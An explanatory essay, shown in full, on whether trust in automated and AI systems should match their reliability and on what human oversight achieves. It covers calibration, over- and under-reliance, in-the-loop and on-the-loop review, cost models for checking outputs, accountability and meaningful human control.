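# Should trust in automated systems match their reliability, and does human oversight work?

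## What trust, reliance and human oversight mean

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots and software that scores benefit claims, marks suspect regions on medical scans or answers questions about an illness. People are often advised to trust such systems only as far as they are reliable, and to have a person oversee them. "Trust" and "oversee" each have several meanings, and some of the disagreement about this advice comes from confusing those meanings.

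Research on trust in automation and on human oversight began with people at control panels. The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust may shape how people deal with machines much as it shapes how they deal with one another, as Lee and See recount in *Trust in Automation* (2004). For decades, including when Lisanne Bainbridge published her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", the cases came mainly from aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. As software spread to hospitals and public offices, the same questions arose there, and the European Union's AI Act now requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) find that the old problems remain and are complicated by AI systems' opacity, their probabilistic outputs and accuracy that can drift after installation. People who rely on these newer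 systems are also less exposed to the systems' mistakes than a pilot aboard an aircraft is to an autopilot's. If a caseworker relies wrongly on a risk score, for example, the claimant loses the benefit.

### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

Reliability is how often a system's output is correct for a stated task and a stated population of cases. For example, a navigation app might find a sensible route on 98 out of 100 trips on city streets, but on only 80 out of 100 on mountain roads in winter, where news of closures arrives late. Any figure for the app's reliability therefore has to specify the roads it covers.

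Trust is what a driver expects of a navigation app, and reliance is what she does with it, such as following its directions. A person can easily have one without the other. The driver may think highly of the app but leave it off because she has driven to work for ten years. Her brother may distrust it because it once sent him down a farm track, but still follow it in a foreign city. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) allows for cases like his, in which someone has little trust in a system but may still have to rely on it.

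If the company behind the app also sells a record of everywhere she has been, she has less reason to trust it, even though its routes are as good as before and its reliability is unchanged. Trustworthiness is broader than reliability and covers whatever makes a system, or the body that runs it, deserve trust. *Update Opacity* (2026) compares official definitions of the two terms. It takes its definition of reliability, continued correct operation under expected conditions, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and lists reliability as one of its characteristics, along with accountability, privacy and controllability.

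Lee and See, two engineers then at the University of Iowa, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. The most widely used definition at the time, from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to action. Lee and See separate trust from action using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, the operator's confidence in her own skill and the effort of switching the machine on can all affect whether trust leads to use. If trust meant using the machine, an operator who had no time to switch it on would count as distrusting it.

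Some experiments support distinguishing trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI systems without changing how far they trusted them. In an older experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically. The psychologist Bonnie Muir had predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly. Participants' reliance, however, mostly stayed the same. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues report in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that participants rarely switched subsystems between manual and automatic control within a session, even after failures.

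People who are disposed to trust automation can still supervise it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. This is a single surprising result, so it is weak evidence. Lee and See suggest, only as something to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

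The distinction between trust and reliance is harder to maintain in experiments. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user goes along with a system's predictions. But a doctor who agrees nine times in ten with a system that reads scans may be deferring to it, or may have reached the same diagnosis independently. A reported rise in "trust" may therefore be a rise in agreement, so readers of these studies have to check which one the researchers recorded.

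The claimant whose file the software scores can trust or distrust the system, but only the caseworker can rely on it, because the caseworker decides whether to accept or reject its output. An experimental finding about caseworkers may therefore not hold for claimants, and vice versa.

### How trust can fit a system, and what it rests on

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and distrust lies below it.

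Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a poor system nearly as much as an excellent one, so her trust is an almost flat line on the graph. That line still crosses the diagonal somewhere, and her trust in a system at that point will look perfectly calibrated. This is one reason for a stricter test in the automation literature, which *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* cites. Under that test, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it.

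Trust can also match a single system's average reliability while being too high or too low for particular kinds of case. Suppose a screening tool is correct on 95% of routine files and 60% of unusual ones, and nine files in ten are routine. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A caseworker who expects it to be right about nine times in ten, whatever the file, is well calibrated on average. But she is a little too wary of the routine files and much too confident about the unusual ones, where checking would be more useful. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on AI systems that explain their outputs, emphasises recognising situations of high and low reliability and adapting to them, rather than average trust.

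Specificity, the third term, describes what a person's trust applies to. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions, as when a driver believes the app's routes but not its arrival times. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Lee and See's example of misplaced trust, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, shows the danger of trust that doesn't follow such changes. The ship's autopilot had lost the satellite signal and was steering by dead reckoning, without correcting for wind and tide. The crew kept trusting the navigation system, though their long experience of it no longer reflected how well it was working. According to Lee and See, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

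The graph needs trust and capability on a common scale, but a questionnaire score of five out of seven can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 90%. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman avoided this problem in 1998 by defining trust as the perceived probability that a system will prove reliable in a given situation, so that both axes show probabilities. Dzindolet and colleagues call this model especially promising. However, it treats trust as only an estimate of performance, and Lee and See think that trust rests on more than that.

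Lee and See name three grounds for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, predictability and competence at the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer and his co-authors give as the grounds for trust between people. People also infer one ground from another, for instance when they conclude from a good record that the mechanism is sound. Trust based on a single ground tends to be volatile, according to research on trust between people, and Lee and See use this to explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

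Trust in software only partly resembles trust in people. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) accepts that ability applies reasonably well to software, but objects that benevolence and integrity are hard to apply to something that is not an agent. For a public system, these two qualities can be attributed to the agency that uses it, which has purposes and obligations even if its software has none. A claimant may accept that a fraud score is accurate and still distrust the office that ordered it. The advice to match trust to reliability concerns only the performance ground, so it does not address her complaint.

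### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) is the source of the standard names for failures of reliance. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Because "misuse" of AI now commonly means use for harmful ends, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are clearer terms. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that one should have accepted.

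Over-reliance and under-reliance are judged against what a rational person would do, not by how much someone uses an aid. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, a rational person relies on an aid when doing so increases gains or reduces losses, and ignores it when ignoring it does. In their work, students looked for a camouflaged soldier on slides with the help of a fallible detector. The researchers measured over-reliance as the probability that a student erred when the detector erred, and under-reliance as the probability that a student erred when the detector was right. Calculating these probabilities requires the correct answer for every slide, and outside the laboratory the correct answers are often unknown.

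Under-reliance is easy to overlook because it rarely ends in an accident such as a ship running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, which Dzindolet's group describes, 67% of college students ignored an aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

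False alarms are a common reason operators ignore alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the target event is. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault. In 100,000 checks, it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that most of its warnings are false, but will sooner or later ignore a real fault.

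Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever the designers did not automate. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so designers share the blame when an operator is careless.

### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

Forms of oversight differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. With a human in the loop, a caseworker must approve each benefit decision before the letter goes out. With a human on the loop, letters go out automatically unless a supervisor who watches for odd ones stops them. In a third arrangement, a team reviews last quarter's decisions in bulk, long after the letters have arrived, and can change or withdraw the system. This third form can catch problems that the others miss. A reviewer looking at one file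 cannot see that the system errs twice as often for one group of claimants as for another, because that pattern appears only when many decisions are compared.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, hold that the first two forms differ in kind. The person in the loop is constitutive, because the process produces no output without her. The person on the loop is corrective, because she stands outside the normal process and can prevent, modify or override its result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, adopts this distinction and concludes that only the corrective role is oversight, so a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides none. On this account, periodic review is also corrective, but delayed.

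Other sources use these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), drawing on 2019 EU guidance, treats the human in the loop as a full form of oversight and associates the human on the loop with low-risk systems. It adds a "human in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system. Some of the confusion comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), combines meanings from several fields: in aviation, a user who prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person whose feedback trains a model.

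Baum and Laux's distinction is useful, whatever the forms are called, because it separates whether a decision needs a person from whether that person checks it. A caseworker who approves every letter may also read each one, but her signature shows only that she approved it. The distinction also matters in law. Many readers take Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, on decisions "based solely on automated processing", to require a person in the loop, whereas Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires something structurally different.

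### Layers and aims of oversight

Gaube, Langer and their co-authors, whose framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong dose is not exercising oversight in this sense, because someone must assign the role and train the person who fills it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person at a screen does not by itself make it effective.

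Human oversight has at least three layers, which Gaube and colleagues illustrate with examples from radiology. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for drift over many scans and eventually retrains the model. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer requires retraining based on patient reports. One person can hold several roles. A radiologist who reads scans with the tool is its user, and she is also its overseer when she overrides a finding and reports a pattern of errors.

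In every layer the overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and each step has preconditions. To monitor, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. The group applied a template based on this scheme to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These trials examined whether the template helps people think an arrangement through. They did not measure harm, which is the criterion in the definition.

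Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. *Handover* means that a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which requires enough awareness of the situation to do so safely. *Error detection* means identifying inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. The errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to recognise them, and the available remedies must be effective. *Synergy* requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that human and system together do better than either would alone. An overseer can detect most errors and still make the overall results worse. If a tool makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its overseer corrects 6 of them but changes 8 correct outputs into wrong ones, the cases end with 12 errors.

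## The argument that trust should match reliability

The advice to trust an automated system only as far as it is reliable rests on an argument about consequences. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea of trusting by degrees back to the Bhagavad Gita. They date its application to computers to the 1980s, when researchers noticed that people accepted advice from decision aids even when it was clearly wrong. Researchers still have no agreed definition of appropriate trust, but the advice depends on something like this argument:

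1. Relying on a system's output is right when it has better expected results than the alternatives, such as checking the output or deciding without the system.
2. The more reliable the system is, the better the expected results of relying on it.
3. The more people trust a system, the more they rely on it.
4. So people who trust a system more than its reliability warrants will sometimes rely on it when they should not, and cause harm that they could have avoided.
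5. People who trust it less than its reliability warrants will sometimes turn down good outputs and lose the benefit.
6. Trust should therefore match reliability.

The argument assumes that trust drives reliance, but this holds only loosely. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system (software that gives specialist advice) helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Correcting people's trust does little good if their behaviour doesn't change. How often this happens in ordinary work is unclear, because most of the evidence comes from artificial settings. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate trust and found laboratory and online studies but no field studies.

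The argument supports raising trust that is too low as well as lowering trust that is too high. Anyone who uses it to argue for less trust therefore needs the further premise that people currently trust the system more than its reliability warrants. Suppose a public campaign lowers the share of a chatbot's answers that people expect to be correct from 90% to 70%. If 65% of the answers are correct, the campaign has brought expectations closer to the truth. If 95% are correct, expectations were already slightly too low, and the campaign has made them much too low.

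For this reason, Wischnewski and colleagues' survey excluded studies that raised or lowered trust without comparing it with what the system could do. A poll showing high public trust in AI also lacks this comparison. Designers can also err by treating every rise in trust as a success, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) urges them to calibrate trust instead of only trying to increase it.

### When an output is worth checking

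A person can rely on a system and still check its outputs before accepting them. The premise about expected results determines whether she should. Let r be the system's reliability, q the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from an uncaught error, and k the resources a check uses.

If a caseworker accepts an output unchecked, it is wrong with probability 1 − r, so the expected loss is (1 − r) × L. If she checks it, a loss occurs only when the output is wrong and she misses the error. The expected loss falls to (1 − r) × (1 − q) × L, but she has spent k. The check has saved (1 − r) × q × L on average, so it is worth making when

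(1 − r) × q × L > k

Suppose software in a benefits office prepares decisions on claims. An uncaught error costs £2,000 on average, and a check costs £15 in caseworker time and catches 60% of errors. If the software is right 95% of the time, a check saves an average of £60 (0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000), but if it is right 99.5% of the time, a check saves only £6. Checking is worth the cost only if the software is right less than 98.75% of the time.

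That break-even point is specific to this office and this kind of claim. The table shows how it changes with the stakes and the checker if each check still costs £15.

| Reliability | Chance that a check catches an error | Loss from an uncaught error | Average saving from a check | Worth £15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | £2,000 | £60 | Yes |
| 99.5% | 60% | £2,000 | £6 | No |
| 99.5% | 60% | £20,000 | £60 | Yes |
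| 95% | 10% | £2,000 | £10 | No |

If an error would cost £20,000, perhaps because a wrong refusal leads to an eviction, even the very reliable system needs checking. Checking the much less reliable system wastes money if a hurried caseworker catches only one error in ten. How much people should rely on a system therefore depends on the stakes and on how many errors the checker catches, as well as on the system's reliability.

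The rule only compares checking an output with accepting it, which leaves out other options. The hurried caseworker's checks aren't worth making, but the software still causes an expected loss of £100 per unchecked file. The office may do better to give her more time, or to decide claims without the software. The rule also assumes that checks never turn a correct output into a wrong one, but they sometimes do.

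In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) works out a related rule in which the checker also chooses how long to look. Finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and a missed error takes up c minutes of someone's time later. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each extra minute of looking adds less to that chance than the one before.

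If a share p of drafts contains an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of roughly p/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if p is greater than κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%. The worker should check only if the error rate is above this threshold, and for longer the worse the drafts are. If she knows the true error rate and checks optimally, about 0.85% of drafts will still contain an error after checking, however far above the threshold the original rate was.

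Lijo also models the time lost to misplaced trust. A worker who believes the drafts contain a tenth as many errors as they do looks about 12 minutes faster per task, but the extra errors make her 33.5 minutes slower overall. A worker who believes they contain ten times as many errors as they do loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that anyone who has to be wrong should be wrong "in the paranoid direction". This qualifies the idea that trust should match reliability, since a person who is unsure of a system's reliability should lean towards distrust.

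However, this advice holds only for systems that make enough errors to need checking. The figure for over-trust assumes an error rate more than ten times that threshold. Below the threshold, over-trust does no harm and checking wastes time.

Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. Compared with when it received the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it received a rate one-tenth as high. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs with the lower rate and in none with the true rate. The reviewer was a single model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people.

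There is some evidence that how much people check AI outputs depends on effort and stakes as well as trust. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes experiments in which participants engaged more with AI outputs when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. *PA-User* (2026) models a similar trade-off with simulated users, who accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust, the stakes and the effort they have left. When the stakes are zero, they accept everything. An office that wants its caseworkers to check more can therefore make checking easier instead of trying to make them more suspicious.

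### Why matching an average is not enough

Suppose a system answers yes or no and is right 90% of the time. A user who knows this figure might try to match it by accepting 90% of the answers, picked at random, and doing the opposite of the other 10%. She will be right when she accepts a correct answer, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and when she reverses a wrong one, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. That makes her right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if she had accepted every answer.

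A user's trust can match a system's reliability exactly and still make her decisions worse. Researchers may also judge such trust appropriate. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the typical test of appropriate trust varies how trustworthy a system is and measures how much people rely on it. A user who accepts 90% of answers from a 90% reliable system and 70% from a 70% reliable one would pass, even if she picked her rejections at random.

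She lacks resolution, the ability to tell the cases the system handles well from those it handles badly. Suppose the system still applies last year's rules to one file in ten, and gets only 18% of those files right, compared with 98% of the rest. Its overall reliability is still 90%. A colleague who can recognise the affected files reverses the system's answers on them and accepts the others. The colleague also accepts 90% of the answers, but is right 96.4% of the time.

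*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, proposes judging reliance output by output, using the share of correct answers a user accepts and the share of wrong answers the user catches. These rates clearly distinguish the two users. The first accepts 90% of correct answers and catches 10% of wrong ones, while her colleague accepts 98% and catches 82%.

Reversing an answer helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time on that kind of case, which is unusual. More often, resolution helps people decide what to check. Suppose the benefits office's software is right on 99.5% of routine files and 90% of unusual ones, and nine files in ten are routine. On average, 1.45% of its decisions are wrong, and a check costs £15 and saves £17.40. An office that knows only the average should therefore check every file, spending £1,500 per 100 files to save £1,740, a gain of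 £240. An office with the same software and caseworkers that can tell the two kinds of file apart will check only the ten unusual ones, spending £150 to save £1,200, a gain of £1,050.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), another preprint by an independent researcher, estimates how much of an AI tool's output a person would have to review to keep errors below 1%. The tests covered six kinds of document work in financial services, with four AI models and three set-ups. When a tool gave only its answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any of them, so had to review 100%. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

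The saving came from information about which answers were more likely to be wrong, not from better answers. Accuracy was slightly lower with citations and confidence statements (94.8%) than without (96.2%). Actual savings may be smaller, because these are calculations from scored outputs and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents that were cleaner than real ones. Stated confidence is also sometimes of little use. When the tools summarised real filings, their confidence separated correct output from incorrect barely better than chance.

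Ahuja's results also show that a model's overall accuracy can be badly misleading. One model was right on 92.7% of all items, but on only 31.9% of those that involved reconciling account balances.

### Trust in people and trust in tools

Some philosophers would object that the argument misuses the word "trust". Karen Jones argued in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents with wills, including firms and government bodies (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Wischnewski and colleagues also distinguish trust from reliance, noting that people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but not when an object fails. They add that users often treat automated systems as if they were people, and so move from relying on them to trusting them.

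The argument requires only an attitude that makes people more willing to act on a system's outputs. Expecting the outputs to be correct is enough, whether or not that expectation counts as trust. The argument does not cover trust in the agency that runs the system, a kind of trust that Jones's account allows.

A related difficulty is that, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers treat the absence of monitoring as essential to trust. In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo describes trust as delegation without supervision. If Taddeo is right, a caseworker who checks every output does not trust the system at all, however reliable they think it is. Deciding how much to trust the system then means deciding how much of its work to leave unsupervised, which the checking rule determines.

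Taddeo sees problems with both constant supervision and none. A society that trusted no doctors, teachers or drivers would spend much of its time supervising them, and machine-learning systems would be impractical if people had to supervise every run. Without any supervision, people "trust and forget", and remember the technology only when something goes badly wrong. She considers trust in digital technology correct when it avoids this kind of forgetting.

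In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill disputes the assumption that societies need more trust. She points out that the people who invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She wants people to place and refuse trust intelligently, task by task. For example, she would trust a particular schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

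Like proponents of matching trust to reliability, O'Neill thinks that neither more trust nor less is a sensible goal in itself. But she differs from them in looking for honesty as well as competence and reliability, and in placing most of the responsibility on those who want to be trusted. An institution can't rebuild trust directly, because other people decide whether to trust it. It can only be trustworthy and give people usable evidence of that.

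### Improving the system or warning its users

When trust exceeds reliability, one can raise reliability instead of lowering trust. In the benefits office, a system that is right 95% of the time costs £55 per file even with checks, made up of £15 for the check and £40 for the errors the check misses. A system that is right 99.5% of the time costs £10 per file without checks, so the office should be willing to pay up to £45 per file for the improvement. This is consistent with the argument, which requires only that trust and reliability match. Until the better system arrives, caseworkers still have to decide how far to rely on the one they have.

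Smaller improvements in reliability can save the office money but leave claimants worse off. Suppose the software's reliability rises from 98% to 98.8%. At 98%, a check saves £24, so the office checks every file, and 0.8% of files still go out with an error. At 98.8%, a check saves £14.40, slightly less than it costs, so the office stops checking, and 1.2% of files go out with an error. The total cost per file, counting both checks and errors, falls from £31 to £24 because the office no longer pays for checks. But without those checks, claimants are 50% more likely to receive a wrong decision.

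Warning users is easier than improving the system, but a general warning that a system makes mistakes doesn't help anyone find them. It does harm if it only makes people reject more outputs at random. With the 90% reliable yes/no system, a user who has been accepting everything loses eight percentage points of accuracy for every 10% of answers she reverses at random. Some people also avoid software once they have seen it err, and a general warning may worsen their under-reliance.

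Specific information can have the opposite effect. In a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe, participants used a device that helps soldiers identify whom they are facing. Participants who knew the device's reliability trusted it more and relied on it more than those who did not. The objection is therefore a good one against blanket warnings, but it does not rule out warnings that name the cases in which a system tends to fail.

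### People who cannot calibrate and people who cannot refuse

To match trust to reliability, a person needs to know how reliable the system is, and citizens rarely do. Published test scores are a poor substitute. *CRiDiT* (2026), a paper on a testbed for trust calibration, points out that a benchmark score is a single number that measures general capability, not capability on the task at hand.

Experience doesn't help much either, because errors are rare and a citizen sees few cases. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. By the same formula, the benefits office would need 239 files without an error before it could stop checking. An office can collect that many in a week or two, but a claimant has only one file.

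Sometimes nobody can measure reliability directly. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a student will graduate within four years. When the algorithm makes its prediction, there is no outcome yet to check it against.

A person who trusts an unreliable system may have done nothing wrong. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, which requires that the trusted party be trustworthy, from justified trust, which sometimes does not. If an agency advertises its chatbot as 99% accurate and a claimant has no reason to doubt the figure, her trust may be justified even if the figure is false. The agency is at fault for the mismatch, and telling her to calibrate better would blame the wrong party.

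These difficulties suggest that much of the duty to match reliance to reliability falls on whoever deploys the system. The deployer sees many cases, chooses the tasks and decides how much time there is for checking. Taddeo reaches a similar conclusion. She accepts that design can help, for example by telling users that an algorithm chose their search results to suit their profile, but regards such fixes as ad hoc. She argues that in the longer term societies need norms that require transparency, meaningful human oversight and liability for designers, providers and users.

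Deployers have mixed motives, however. In her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill observes that badly placed trust can benefit those who deceive others. She thinks a well-conducted audit can help by giving people reasons to trust or to refuse trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted by Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, she argues that people need information they can check for themselves, and that giving them large amounts they cannot check does not help.

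The argument so far applies to people who can accept, check or reject a system's output. People about whom a system decides, such as claimants, usually can't do any of these, so the premise that trust drives reliance doesn't apply to them, and trusting the system less would not protect them from its errors. The same person may be in both positions. A claimant can ignore what the agency's chatbot tells her about what she can claim, but she can't opt out of the score when she submits the claim.

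O'Neill notes in the same lectures that when people have no choice, their behavior is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. People who seriously mistrust their tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. A claimant who mistrusts the scoring software has no such alternative, so an agency can't treat a steady flow of claims as a sign of public confidence.

Her trust may still affect what she does after the decision. If she assumes the software is always right, she may not appeal against a wrong refusal. Dwork and Minow suggest that distrust, and the vigilance that comes with it, can protect people from exploitation. But they also point out that a right to appeal to a human is of little use to people who don't know there is a score.

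Such a person may care less about average reliability than about how often the system is wrong about people like her. Taddeo cites the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had wrongly classed 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. A judge whose trust matched the overall accuracy of COMPAS would have had no reason to notice this difference.

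The checking rule also depends on whose losses are counted. In the benefits office, the £2,000 loss from a wrong refusal falls mainly on the claimant, while the office pays the £15 for a check. If a wrong decision costs the office only £100 in extra work, checking the 95% reliable system saves the office £3 on average. That is less than the £15 it pays, so the office will skip a check that would have saved £60 on average once the claimant's losses are included.

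Dwork and Minow argue that the greater the risk, the more deployers should invest in ways of correcting errors, since otherwise the people subject to these systems bear all the risk. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, which is good evidence of trustworthiness because the shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers. An office that had to compensate claimants in full for its errors would be vulnerable in the same way, and the £2,000 would then appear in its own accounts.

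## What human oversight is meant to achieve

The rule for deciding when to check an output counts only the losses that checking prevents. People also want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with preventing errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same software, DocBot, to write treatment plans. AutoMedica sends the plans straight to its patients, while BetterTogether has a doctor review them first. A patient might choose BetterTogether because she expects the doctor to catch mistakes. She might also want someone who can explain the plan, change it if she objects, or answer for it if it harms her.

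Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, separate these roles and add others, such as correcting bias and protecting people's dignity. Each role is a different reason for oversight, and a doctor who fills one well may fail at the rest.

### Knowledge that the system lacks

The accuracy argument rests on the claims that a reviewer has information about a case that the system lacks, and that the two make different mistakes. In an example from In-Mind, DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, then of 100 patients, both will be right about 72, DocBot alone about 18, the doctor alone about 8, and neither about 2.

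The doctor and DocBot will disagree about 26 patients, and DocBot will be right about 18 of them. If the doctor always overrides DocBot, accuracy will fall from 90% to 80%. If she could override it only for the 8 patients she is right about, accuracy would rise to 98%. But if she is also wrong about every patient DocBot gets wrong, she cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

The doctor needs both expertise and the ability to tell when to prefer her own judgement over the software's output. This is easiest when she has a fact the software lacks, such as a symptom the patient mentioned but nobody recorded.

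*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a real case of this kind, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts that review helped Taylor but doubts that a general right to review would reduce errors. People whom the system rightly refused will appeal too, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from those it wrongly refused. Wealth or social class may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. A reviewer who wrongly reverses a refusal gives money to someone who doesn't qualify or, in a bail case, may release someone who commits a violent crime.

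He adds that new facts matter only if the law leaves room for them. A driver's explanation can matter under a rule to "drive reasonably", but not under a limit of 50 miles per hour. This point is weaker in Taylor's case, because she wasn't asking for an exception. Even under a strict speed limit, a driver can be wrongly fined if the camera misreads a number plate.

Huq argues that an agency with bad data should fix the data, and that correcting one victim at a time may delay the repair. But the agency first has to find out that its data are bad, and he allows that individual reviews, along with audits, might help it do so. The accuracy argument is therefore strongest where the people affected know relevant facts that the reviewer can verify. Whether overrides help in practice has to be measured, and Huq reads the studies as mostly discouraging.

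### Someone to answer for the decision

DocBot can't lose its licence or pay damages, so a patient it harms may want a person to explain what happened and face the consequences. A human overseer could do this even if she never improved any of DocBot's plans. But if she lacked the knowledge, time or authority to change the plan that caused the harm, she would be blamed for something she could not prevent.

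It is often unclear who should be held responsible when an automated system is wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that helps diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, by classifying bone marrow cells. If the diagnosis is wrong, the fault may lie with the doctor who accepted it without enough scrutiny, the developer whose model was overconfident, or the hospital that used the software without safeguards. Gitau regards the question as unresolved in philosophy and law.

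The hospital itself could also answer for DocBot by explaining DocBot's mistakes and compensating every patient harmed, without having a doctor review any plans. If answerability means only that, it requires a responsible organisation but no reviewer. However, an organisation can act only through its staff, and a promise of compensation doesn't ensure that any of them is trying to prevent the harm. To ensure that, particular people have to understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects.

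### Meaningful human control

Much of the thinking about this kind of responsibility comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force. They fear a responsibility gap, in which a weapon kills civilians and nobody can fairly be held to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

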